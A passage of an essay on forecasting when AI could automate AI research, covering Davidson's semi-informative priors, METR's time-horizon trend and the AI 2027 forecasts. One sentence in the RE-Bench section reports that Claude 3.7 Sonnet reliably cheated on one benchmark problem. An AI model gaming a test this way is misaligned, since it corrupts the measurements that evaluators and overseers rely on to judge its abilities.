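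If some trials have succeeded, the rule is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes in *n* trials. This is the share of successes after adding two imaginary trials, one success and one failure.

Those imaginary trials cause problems early on, because they make the rule give a 50% chance of success before any real trial. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, points out that when the field began in 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes the same criticism, and Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* offers a variant that avoids the problem. After 68 failures,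 the trial length hardly affects the forecast, but the 50% starting assumption still does.

### Davidson's version

Davidson replaced the 50% with a number that the forecaster chooses, *f*, the chance of success on the very first trial. He kept one imaginary success but changed the number of imaginary failures from one to 1/*f* − 1, so that successes make up a fraction *f* of the imaginary trials. Add *n* real failures, and there is one success in *n* + 1/*f* trials. The chance of success on the next trial is therefore:

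1/(*n* + 1/*f*)

When *f* = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. With *f* = 1/300, the chance starts at 1/300 and falls to 1/368 after 68 failures.

To get the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials, multiply together the chances that each of them fails, and subtract the result from 1. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves:

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1)

Davidson counted 64 yearly failures to develop AGI by 2020 and estimated the chance of success in the next 16 years. Laplace's rule gives 16/81, or about 20%, for AGI by 2036, and setting *f* = 1/300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%.

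The lower *f* is, the less the failures matter. Sixty-eight failures lower Laplace's estimate from 1/2 to 1/70, but lower an estimate of 1/300 only to 1/368. Setting *f* = 1/300 amounts to expecting even odds of success within the first 299 years, so 68 years of failure are little reason to lower the estimate.

Davidson also let the forecaster choose how quickly failures change the estimate, by using more or less than one imaginary success. Suppose *f* is 1/100 and a century passes without success. With one imaginary success, the yearly chance falls to 1/200. With a tenth of one, it falls to 1/1100, which Davidson thought was far too large a drop. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, which he thought was too small a drop. He preferred values between a half and one, a range in which the choice makes little difference when *f* is small.

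### Where *f* comes from

Davidson chose *f* by asking what kind of thing AGI is, and how often things of that kind succeed. He used four reference classes.

| Reference class | What it suggests for *f* | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | Most |
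| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first row, a supplement to the report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists scientific and technological successes and how long each took. Physicists went from not knowing about the electron in 1895 to the standard model of particle physics by 1970. The strong nuclear force was unknown in 1930, and there was a nuclear power plant by 1951. Steam took far longer, from the first commercial engine in 1712 to 80% of American power in 1860. The main report counts 11 examples with a median of 75 years, while the supplement gives a mean of 78. (Both figures check out if you count the discovery of how DNA works separately from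 modern gene editing.)

If AGI is like these examples, *f* should be between 1/100 and 1/50. But Davidson picked them because they succeeded, and nobody keeps a comparable list of fields where researchers gave up. AGI may also be harder than most of the examples, or need thousands of separate systems. He allowed for these problems by cutting *f* to 1/300, which means a 25% chance of success in the first century. He called that "roughly right" for a conservative view.

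The other rows mostly limit how high *f* can be. If researchers are working on ten transformative technologies and you expect fewer than one to succeed in two decades, you can't give each of them a high chance of success per year. The conjectures have the best data, from the research group AI Impacts, but proving a theorem isn't much like building a machine that can do nearly everything.

Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

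### The chance by mid-2025

Now suppose it is 1 January 2024, and the question is whether an automated AI researcher will exist by 1 July 2025. That is one and a half yearly trials. (The deadline of 31 July allows another month, which raises the figures below by about a twentieth.)

Counting from 1956, there have been 68 failures. With *f* = 1/300, the chance is 1.5/(68 + 1.5 + 299) = 1.5/368.5, or 0.4%. With Laplace's *f* = 1/2, it is 1.5/(68 + 1.5 + 1) = 1.5/70.5, or 2.1%.

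One could argue that AI research before deep learning was a different project, so the count should start in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current boom. This leaves only 12 failures, and Laplace's rule then gives 1.5/(12 + 1.5 + 1) = 1.5/14.5, or 10%.

| Counting from | *f* = 1/300 | *f* = 1/100 | *f* = 1/2 (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|---|
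| 1956 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 2012 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 10% |

The formula is the same in every cell, but the highest answer is about 25 times the lowest. Almost all of the difference comes from what the forecaster compares the project to. Comparing it to big scientific goals gives well under 1%, whichever year the count starts, while treating deep learning as a new venture about which nothing is known gives 10%.

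I would not give those two answers equal weight, because *f* = 1/300 fits the record better. In January 2012, Laplace's rule gave even odds of an automated AI researcher by that December, which nobody believed. It gave a 1/13 chance that 12 years would pass without one, while *f* = 1/300 gave 96%. Davidson recommends holding several versions and shifting weight towards those that gave a higher probability to what happened. A forecaster who started 2012 with equal confidence in these two would have had 7% of their confidence in Laplace's version by 2024. The forecaster's combined probability of an automated AI researcher by mid-2025 would have been about 1.2%.

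The 2.1% is also close to a ceiling. Even if you had been certain in 1956 that AI would succeed in its first year, 68 failures would lower your estimate for these 18 months to 2.2%. Anyone who wanted a higher figure in 2024 needed a later start date, a different kind of trial, or direct evidence about AI.

A sceptic could start the count earlier, in 5000 BC, because people have always wanted to automate their work. With *f* = 1/300, that lowers Davidson's chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.2%. But a year in ancient Egypt saw far less technical progress than a year in the 20th century. When Davidson weighted the years by estimated technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the chance rose back to 3.1%. Starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have, gives 4.8%. So the start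 date matters a lot only if *f* is high.

### Years that are not alike

Yearly trials have a more obvious flaw, which is that they give 1960 the same weight as 2023. In 1960, a few dozen people did AI research on computers far weaker than a modern phone. By 2023, the field had many thousands of researchers and buildings full of chips.

Davidson's first remedy is to count research effort. He treats each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far as one trial. He used percentages because he didn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required, and because later researchers usually find it harder to make progress than earlier ones. If each researcher-year were a separate trial, most of a fast-growing field's chance of success would fall within a span of about 20 years, which Davidson thought far too confident.

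He then needed a new *f* for these smaller trials. The research effort in American science and technology has grown by about 4.3% a year, so he chose *f* to give the same answers as before for a field growing at that rate. The number of published AI papers grew much faster, by 11.4% a year over two decades. At 11% growth, a year of AI research counts as about two and a half years in a field growing at 4.3%. This raises the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

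The other remedy is to count computing power, with a trial for each 1% increase in the largest amount that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson needed an exchange rate between research and compute. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a certain level of image recognition by a factor of 44 in seven years, which is about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled over the same period. He therefore took one doubling of research to be worth about five doublings of compute, which gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. (The heading on the second table in his report also reads $100 million, but the text makes clear that he meant billion.)

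Davidson was right to call the $100 million figure conservative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that to train.

Davidson also tried basing the compute estimates on biology. A human brain might perform about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, and evolution might have taken about 10⁴¹ operations to produce one. He considered what would follow if AGI had an even chance of arriving by the time a training run used one or the other of these amounts. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, had already used about a third of the smaller amount. These guesses are very speculative, and he didn't literally believe any of them, but they raised his central estimate for compute to 15%.

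| Chance of AGI by 2036 | Low *f* | Central *f* | High *f* | High *f*, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The columns with a higher *f* also assume faster growth in researchers and compute, and half the weight in the central and high compute figures already goes to a late start. For his overall estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the initial weight to each kind of trial and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. After adjusting these weights for the failures up to 2020, he got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

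The same methods apply to mid-2025. Measured by research effort, the 68 years since 1956 count as about 170 ordinary years, and the 18 months from then to mid-2025 count as 3.75. The chance is 3.75/(170 + 3.75 + 299), or 0.8%.

An ordinary field needs about 16 years to double its total research. If five doublings of compute count as much as one doubling of research, each doubling of compute is worth about 3.3 ordinary years. Davidson's figures imply about 59 doublings from the compute a dollar bought in 1956 to the compute used to train GPT-3. If the largest training run then quadrupled every year, the total reached 67 doublings by January 2024, worth about 220 ordinary years. The next 18 months add three more, worth about 10 years. The chance is 10/(220 + 10 + 299), or 1.9%.

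Allowing for the growth in compute makes the estimate nearly five times as high as using calendar years. The estimate is still small, because the same growth means that far more attempts have already failed. The plain average of the three estimates, 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.9%, is about 1%.

### What the formula can't see

All these figures use an *f* that Davidson chose for AGI. An automated AI researcher is an easier target, so its *f* should be higher, though how much higher is a guess. Doubling it to 1/150 raises the calendar-year estimate from 0.4% to 0.7%. Davidson admits that his method is too crude to reflect small changes in the definition, and the reference classes in his table would be much the same for either target.

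Nothing quite like an automated researcher has existed before. The steam engine did not help design better steam engines the way an AI researcher would help design its successor. Davidson replies that several weak comparisons are better than none, provided nobody takes the exact numbers seriously. If he was wrong about *f* by a factor of three either way, the calendar-year figure for mid-2025 could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.9%. No figure in that range would have justified planning for an automated researcher as the likely outcome.

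The formula also ignores the many problems researchers have to solve before they can build AGI. It assumes they were as likely to succeed in 1956 as in any other year, though AGI was surely more likely in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson tested this assumption by splitting AGI into independent parts, all of which researchers must complete. He kept the chance of success in the first century the same, so this moved probability from the early decades to later ones. With two parts, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with 100 parts it rose to 6.9%.

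Those results assume you don't know how many parts are still missing. If you do know, the probability can be much lower. Under Laplace's rule, one missing part has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, but the chance that three independent parts all arrive by then is only 0.8%. A forecaster in January 2024 might have thought that AI still lacked both the ability to work reliably for days and good research taste. If the two were independent, and each had a 2.1% chance of arriving by mid-2025, the chance of both would be about one in 2,000. But they are surely related, since a better model tends to improve at both, so needing both lowers the probability much less than this calculation suggests.

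This method bothers most people because it responds so little to progress in AI. With calendar years and *f* = 1/300, the chance for the coming year falls from 1/368 to 1/369 over 2024, whether the labs spend the year stuck or come within a month of succeeding. Counting compute instead of years helps a little, but a huge training run then counts the same whether it produces a useless model or a brilliant one.

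Davidson deliberately limited the evidence the method uses. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only, once a year, how many researchers and how much compute the field had, and that AGI had not arrived. The answer is a starting point to adjust with other evidence. He thought it better to extend the trend where people can measure progress directly, as with the number of transistors on a chip. For AI research in 2024, the nearest equivalent was the growing length of the tasks that models could complete.

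Direct evidence can also lower the estimate. Davidson warned that his near-term figures were too high, because the AI systems of 2021 were clearly nowhere near AGI. He suggested that readers might want to rule out AGI for the next five years, which included mid-2025. Doing so would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%, so his formula had put about 3.5% on the years from 2021 to 2025. Spread evenly, that is about 1% for any 18 months, the same as the average above. By January 2024, ruling out AGI through 2025 was harder to justify, because GPT-4 could already write useful code.

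### Two other reference classes

You could also ask how often ambitious projects meet their announced dates, rather than how often inventions arrive. President Kennedy promised a Moon landing by the end of the 1960s, and NASA achieved it in 1969. The Human Genome Project started in 1990 with a 15-year plan and finished two years early. America's National Ignition Facility was supposed to achieve fusion ignition by 2012, but did so in December 2022. Japan's Fifth Generation project set out in 1982 to build, within ten years, computers that could reason and converse, but it failed.

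Two of the four projects succeeded, so Laplace's rule gives (2 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 50%, for the next such project. The sample is tiny, and I chose famous cases. More seriously, this reference class doesn't fit mid-2025, because no lab had announced that date for an automated researcher. It better fits OpenAI's hope of having one by March 2028, but in 1961 the Apollo engineers already knew the physics they needed, whereas nobody can yet be sure what an automated researcher requires.

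Sceptics prefer to look at AI researchers' own past forecasts. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. That same year the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 20th century. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. All three were wrong. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which did happen, but took 40.

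Treating each of these predictions as a failed trial produces nonsense, because the answer depends on how many people made predictions. Under Laplace's rule, three failures would give the next prediction a 20% chance of success, and 30 would give it 3%. The predictions also all failed because human-level AI had not arrived, and counting the 68 years of failure already accounts for that. The same series of failed predictions would also come before success whether it arrived in 2025 or 2125.

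The old predictions are better evidence about forecasters than about AI. Some experts who knew the field as well as anyone were confident about a date and wrong by decades, so a confident date deserves less weight than its author gives it. In 2024, that was a good reason to discount Elon Musk's "probably" for the end of 2025, but not to forecast a probability below 1% for mid-2025.

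## Extending the trend in task length

Unlike a base rate, which hardly changes as AI improves, a trend can be updated with every new model if there is a useful quantity to plot. For coding, most forecasters since March 2025 have used METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The trend in that month's data pointed to AI doing month-long software tasks between 2027 and 2029, and no plausible reading of it put that as early as July 2025.

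### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can mark and pays professionals to do them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
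2. Models attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, with software that lets them run code and use tools. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve of success against task length: *p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)). Here *t* is the length of the task and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The fit finds β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*.
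4. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly 50%, so *h* is the model's time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and succeeds 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks, a typical pattern in the study. The curve through those two points gives it a 23% chance on a four-hour task, 14% on an eight-hour task and about 1% on a task that takes a working month.

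The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI spends on it. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running page of results, that agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault.

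### The seven-month doubling

The original study had 170 tasks. The shortest 66 were single steps of a programmer's work, such as picking the shell script out of four files, which took three seconds. Another 97 took people between a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task was to fix the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task was to write code for graphics chips so that a tool for testing trading strategies would run 30 times faster.

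People spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 timed attempts. Only about half of the attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when the study came out in March 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. OpenAI's o3, which Kwa and colleagues added in a revision, reached 110 minutes. Across 12 frontier models, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refitting the trend line each time.

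They trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks are too easy for their length, every model's horizon is overestimated, but the slope stays the same. Even a tenfold error is only 3.3 doublings, which would move a forecast by less than two years.

Some of the growth came from models learning to change course. When Kwa and colleagues read through 31 failed attempts by GPT-4, they found that in 12 of them it had kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later o1 did this in only two of 32, though it gave up too early in half of them. (It was also failing at harder tasks.)

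### From one hour to 27

METR (2026) reissued its estimates that January as version 1.1, using 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more had risen from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
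| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(The 2019 row for version 1.1 reuses the old scores for models before GPT-4.) Only the tasks had changed, not the models. The measured time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

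Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend that month to forecast the longest horizon at the end of 2026. The long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 in case the recent speed-up was real, and gave a 60% chance that the horizon would be between 15 and 40 hours. Weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative.

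By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

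The 27 hours METR reported for the best public models in November came from a new, harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found a doubling time of about 3.6 months with these tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Cotra's guess of 24 hours turned out to be a good one, if you accept the new tasks as a continuation of the old ones.

### Turning the trend into a date

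If the horizon is *h* today, it will be *h* × 2ⁿ after *n* doublings. Setting that equal to a target length and solving for *n* gives the number of doublings still to come. Multiply by the doubling time to get the wait:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / present horizon)

Kwa and colleagues set a target task length of one working month, or 167 hours. Reaching that from one hour in March 2025 takes log₂ 167, or 7.4, doublings. At seven months per doubling, this takes 52 months and ends in mid-2029. At four months per doubling, roughly the pace since 2024, it takes 30 months and ends around September 2027. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, which allows for error in the fit.

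The horizon would have had to double about every 16 days to get there by the end of July 2025. That is about 13 times as fast as the long-run trend and more than five times as fast as the fastest rate in the table. That spring, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* similarly argued that many readers had taken the study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, when its main implication for AGI was that the most aggressive forecasts were less likely.

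The trend of doubling every four months implied a horizon of a little over two hours at the end of July. GPT-5 came out a week later, so OpenAI presumably had it in July. METR measured its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks and about three and a half hours on version 1.1, which was still five or six doublings short of a month.

Nobody could have done this calculation in January 2024, because METR had not yet published the measure. METR later estimated GPT-4's task length at about four minutes, which is 11.3 doublings short of a month. At seven months per doubling, task length would have reached a month in August 2030. To reach a month by July 2025, it would have had to double every 51 days for a year and a half, which is faster than any trend METR has reported since.

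From 27 hours in November 2026, a one-month horizon is only 2.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon reaches a month in early September 2027, almost the same date as the four-month line gave 20 months earlier. At seven months per doubling, it gets there around June 2028. The agreement on September 2027 is slightly lucky, since the two starting points come from different tasks. If the new tasks are harder, so that 27 hours on them equals 54 on the old ones, the date is one doubling earlier, in May 2027.

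### Thompson's countdown

One trend forecast did predict a date in mid-2025. In *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, the commentator Alan Thompson scores how close the world is to AGI as a percentage. In June 2023, when the score was 50%, a reader had GPT-4 extend the curve, which reached 100% on 18 July 2025.

The curve was rising at about that rate. Thompson's score had gone from 39% to 50% in six months, so extending it in a straight line would also have given September 2025. But the scores are Thompson's own judgement of each announcement, and aren't based on a test that someone else could repeat. DeepMind's Gato, a model that could play games and stack blocks, added eight points in 2022, and GPT-4 added six. When AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the score stayed at 94%.

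The other problem is that reaching 100% is a different milestone from having an automated AI researcher. Thompson defines AGI by the abilities of an average person, including physical ones such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture. An AI could run a lab's research without these physical abilities, and a robot that has them might know nothing about training models. The score had reached 98% by July 2026, and the furniture test remained open, according to that month's notes. It had taken 22 months to climb from 50% to 94%, and then 15 months to gain four more points.

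The date was also unstable. In July 2023, a month after the first fit, another reader fitted a polynomial and got October 2026, 15 months later than GPT-4's answer, though the score had risen by at most a few points. In December the first reader had GPT-4 redo the fit with the newer scores, and it gave January 2025, six months earlier than its first answer.

METR's scale has a milder version of the first fault. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way degrees Celsius do. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks. But anyone who doubts a task's length can hire people to do the task and time it again, which isn't possible with a percentage of AGI.

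### Succeeding half the time

Few labs would hand their research to a system that failed half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, but doubled almost equally fast, every 204 days. Requiring 80% success therefore adds about 2.3 doublings to every forecast made from March 2025. The forecast date for month-long tasks moves from mid-2029 to late 2030 or, if horizons double faster, from September 2027 to mid-2028.

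Requiring higher success rates shortens the horizon much more. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores whether an agent's chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer. If it does, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, 90% on nine-minute tasks and 99% on 52-second tasks. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

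Failures matter less when a lab can easily spot them and try again. Three attempts with a 50% chance of success each would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time if they were independent, but real attempts are not. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so retrying would not help with that last group.

### Test tasks and a lab's own work

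METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, but research rarely has either. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes while you work. Models did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on both. This suggests that messiness delays the forecast dates without changing the rate of improvement.

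They also gave models and outside contractors some real tasks from METR's codebase. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A time horizon therefore measures how long tasks take a newcomer. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take someone who knows the project 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

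OpenAI's records of its own research give a result in that range. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A crude fit of METR's kind of curve to each month's two figures suggests that agents succeeded half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, and at this rate agents would reach month-long tasks around May 2029.

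In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reached a gloomier conclusion by looking at 80% success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded that often only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after Naam allowed for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and Google's only on tasks of nine minutes. Extrapolating METR's chart gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% figure had grown much more slowly since June than the chart implies. Slower growth is a more serious objection than messiness because it pushes the date back further with every doubling. However, the evidence for it is only a few months of data from one company.

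There is some reason to expect slower growth on tasks that a program can't grade. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where labs can train models on problems that a computer can check. METR's November tests included designing a new AI evaluation, and its staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An automated researcher would have to choose experiments, which is much more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug.

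### Too few long tasks

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and had estimated how long the rest would take. Collecting better data is slow. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the timing in the original study.

In a note that March, METR (2026) considered how errors in the task lengths might affect its time horizon estimates. One method of correcting for them cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but hardly changed the other models' horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, finds that the time a task takes humans is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has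 a kink between two and 30 minutes.

These errors look smaller when converted from hours of task length to months of progress. A 30% cut is half a doubling, or two months at the four-month pace. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or nearly 15 months. One model's score is therefore too imprecise to show whether a date falls in 2027 or 2028, but no error of this size could have made mid-2025 a plausible date.

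### How long is long enough

Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon for two reasons. Richard Ngo had written that an AI able to match experts who are given a month would also manage large software projects and new scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge that contractors lack.

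The target horizon could easily be different. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, reports forecasters' estimates of the horizon a superhuman coder would need. One expert's average was six weeks, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two working years. The interval given by Eli Lifland, the group's own forecaster, stretched to 1,200 years, because he doubted that METR's tasks were a good proxy for real work and thought an enormous score on them might correspond to only a few months in practice.

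| Target horizon | Doublings from one hour | Date at seven months each | Date at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 4.0 | July 2027 | July 2026 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | Mid-2029 | September 2027 |
| Two working years (4,000 hours) | 12.0 | March 2032 | March 2029 |
| 1,200 working years | 21.2 | Mid-2037 | April 2032 |

If task length doubles every four months, raising the target from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of more than 14,000, delays the forecast by less than five years. A target of sixteen hours now looks too short, since the best public models passed it during 2026 and the labs still needed their engineers.

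Human performance doesn't provide an obvious time horizon to use as a target. METR's method gives the professionals in its study a horizon of about an hour, because many of them gave up on the harder tasks. AI Futures Project thinks this reflects how long people will work on an artificial problem for limited pay. Someone who can write a good short program can usually write a good long one by splitting it into parts and keeping track of them.

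This is also the group's main argument for expecting the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. Once an AI learns to plan, remember and break up large jobs, each further doubling should be easier. Going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks takes many new skills, but going from one-year tasks to hundred-thousand-year tasks, a similar multiple, might take hardly any. The shorter doubling times since 2024 fit this argument, but they could also reflect a one-off gain from labs starting to train models specifically for long sequences of actions, which Kwa and colleagues thought possible. In that case, growth will slow once the easy improvements run out.

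METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date. Kokotajlo's group still gave some weight to faster-than-exponential growth in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. Other forecasters have disputed these forecasts, which also added further steps to the trend. Even with the allowance for faster growth, the most likely year for a superhuman coder was 2027.

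## Estimating the distance from coding tests to research

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, but an engineer at a frontier lab gets a colleague's vague request and half a million lines of code that other people wrote. Forecasters who extend a trend in test results have to allow for this difference. They can require a longer time horizon on the tests than the real work would need, or they can list the abilities that the tests leave out and estimate how long AI will take to gain each one.

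In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried both. They published the forecast to explain why *AI 2027*, released alongside it, treats 2027 as a plausible year for a superhuman coder. Their definition of a superhuman coder is more exact than most. Using 5% of its compute, the AI company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition does not require research taste, but both forecasters guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least as much as a median researcher at a frontier lab.

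Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. The forecast was therefore more a check on the date than its source.

### Demanding a longer time horizon

The simpler method extends METR's trend. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes, the length of the longest tasks on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time. Lifland thought an AI that could do real six-month tasks would be good enough. He raised the target on METR's tests to ten working years because those tests give better feedback than real work, and because the people METR timed were neither the best experts nor familiar with the code. Jurkovic's target was six weeks.

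With Lifland's median inputs, the calculation goes like this:

1. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years, or 20,000 hours, takes 16.3 doublings.
2. At a constant 4.5 months each, the doublings take 73 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each would instead take 10% less time than the one before. In that case *n* doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9) months, which comes to 37.
3. Making the AI fast and cheap enough adds four months. Labs have their models about a month before the public does, which takes one off. That leaves 40 months, ending in mid-2028.
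4. Meanwhile, AI speeds up its own development. By the time the superhuman coder arrives, algorithms are improving 8.5 times as fast as they would without AI. Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to compute, so overall progress is (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75, times as fast.

The last step cuts the wait almost in half. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a run with these median inputs ends in January 2027, compared with September 2028 if the doubling time stays constant.

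Lifland's full simulation, which drew thousands of different inputs, gave a median date of August 2027 for a superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. That implies about a 10% chance by October 2025 and a smaller chance by the end of July 2025. This was the more aggressive of the two methods, and its target did not include choosing experiments.

### RE-Bench

Lifland put more weight on the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems from METR, such as making training code run faster. Each attempt gets a score on a continuous scale where METR's reference solution gets 1.

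Human experts worked on each problem for up to eight hours. Their median score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6, slightly below the eight-hour median, when software ran it many times and kept the best attempt.

People gained a lot from the extra time, while the AI relied heavily on trial and error. In METR's original tests, AI agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, and the humans checked theirs 3.4 times. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting the settings they started with. This approach works well when a program can score each attempt within minutes, but a researcher trying to find out why a model has become worse at long documents has no such program.

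Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems, dropping one because models could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They counted the test as saturated when an AI averaged a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, at no more than a human's cost. Lifland's 80% interval for that date ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. Both intervals began after July 2025, so July would have been early even for saturating the test.

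### Adding up the gaps

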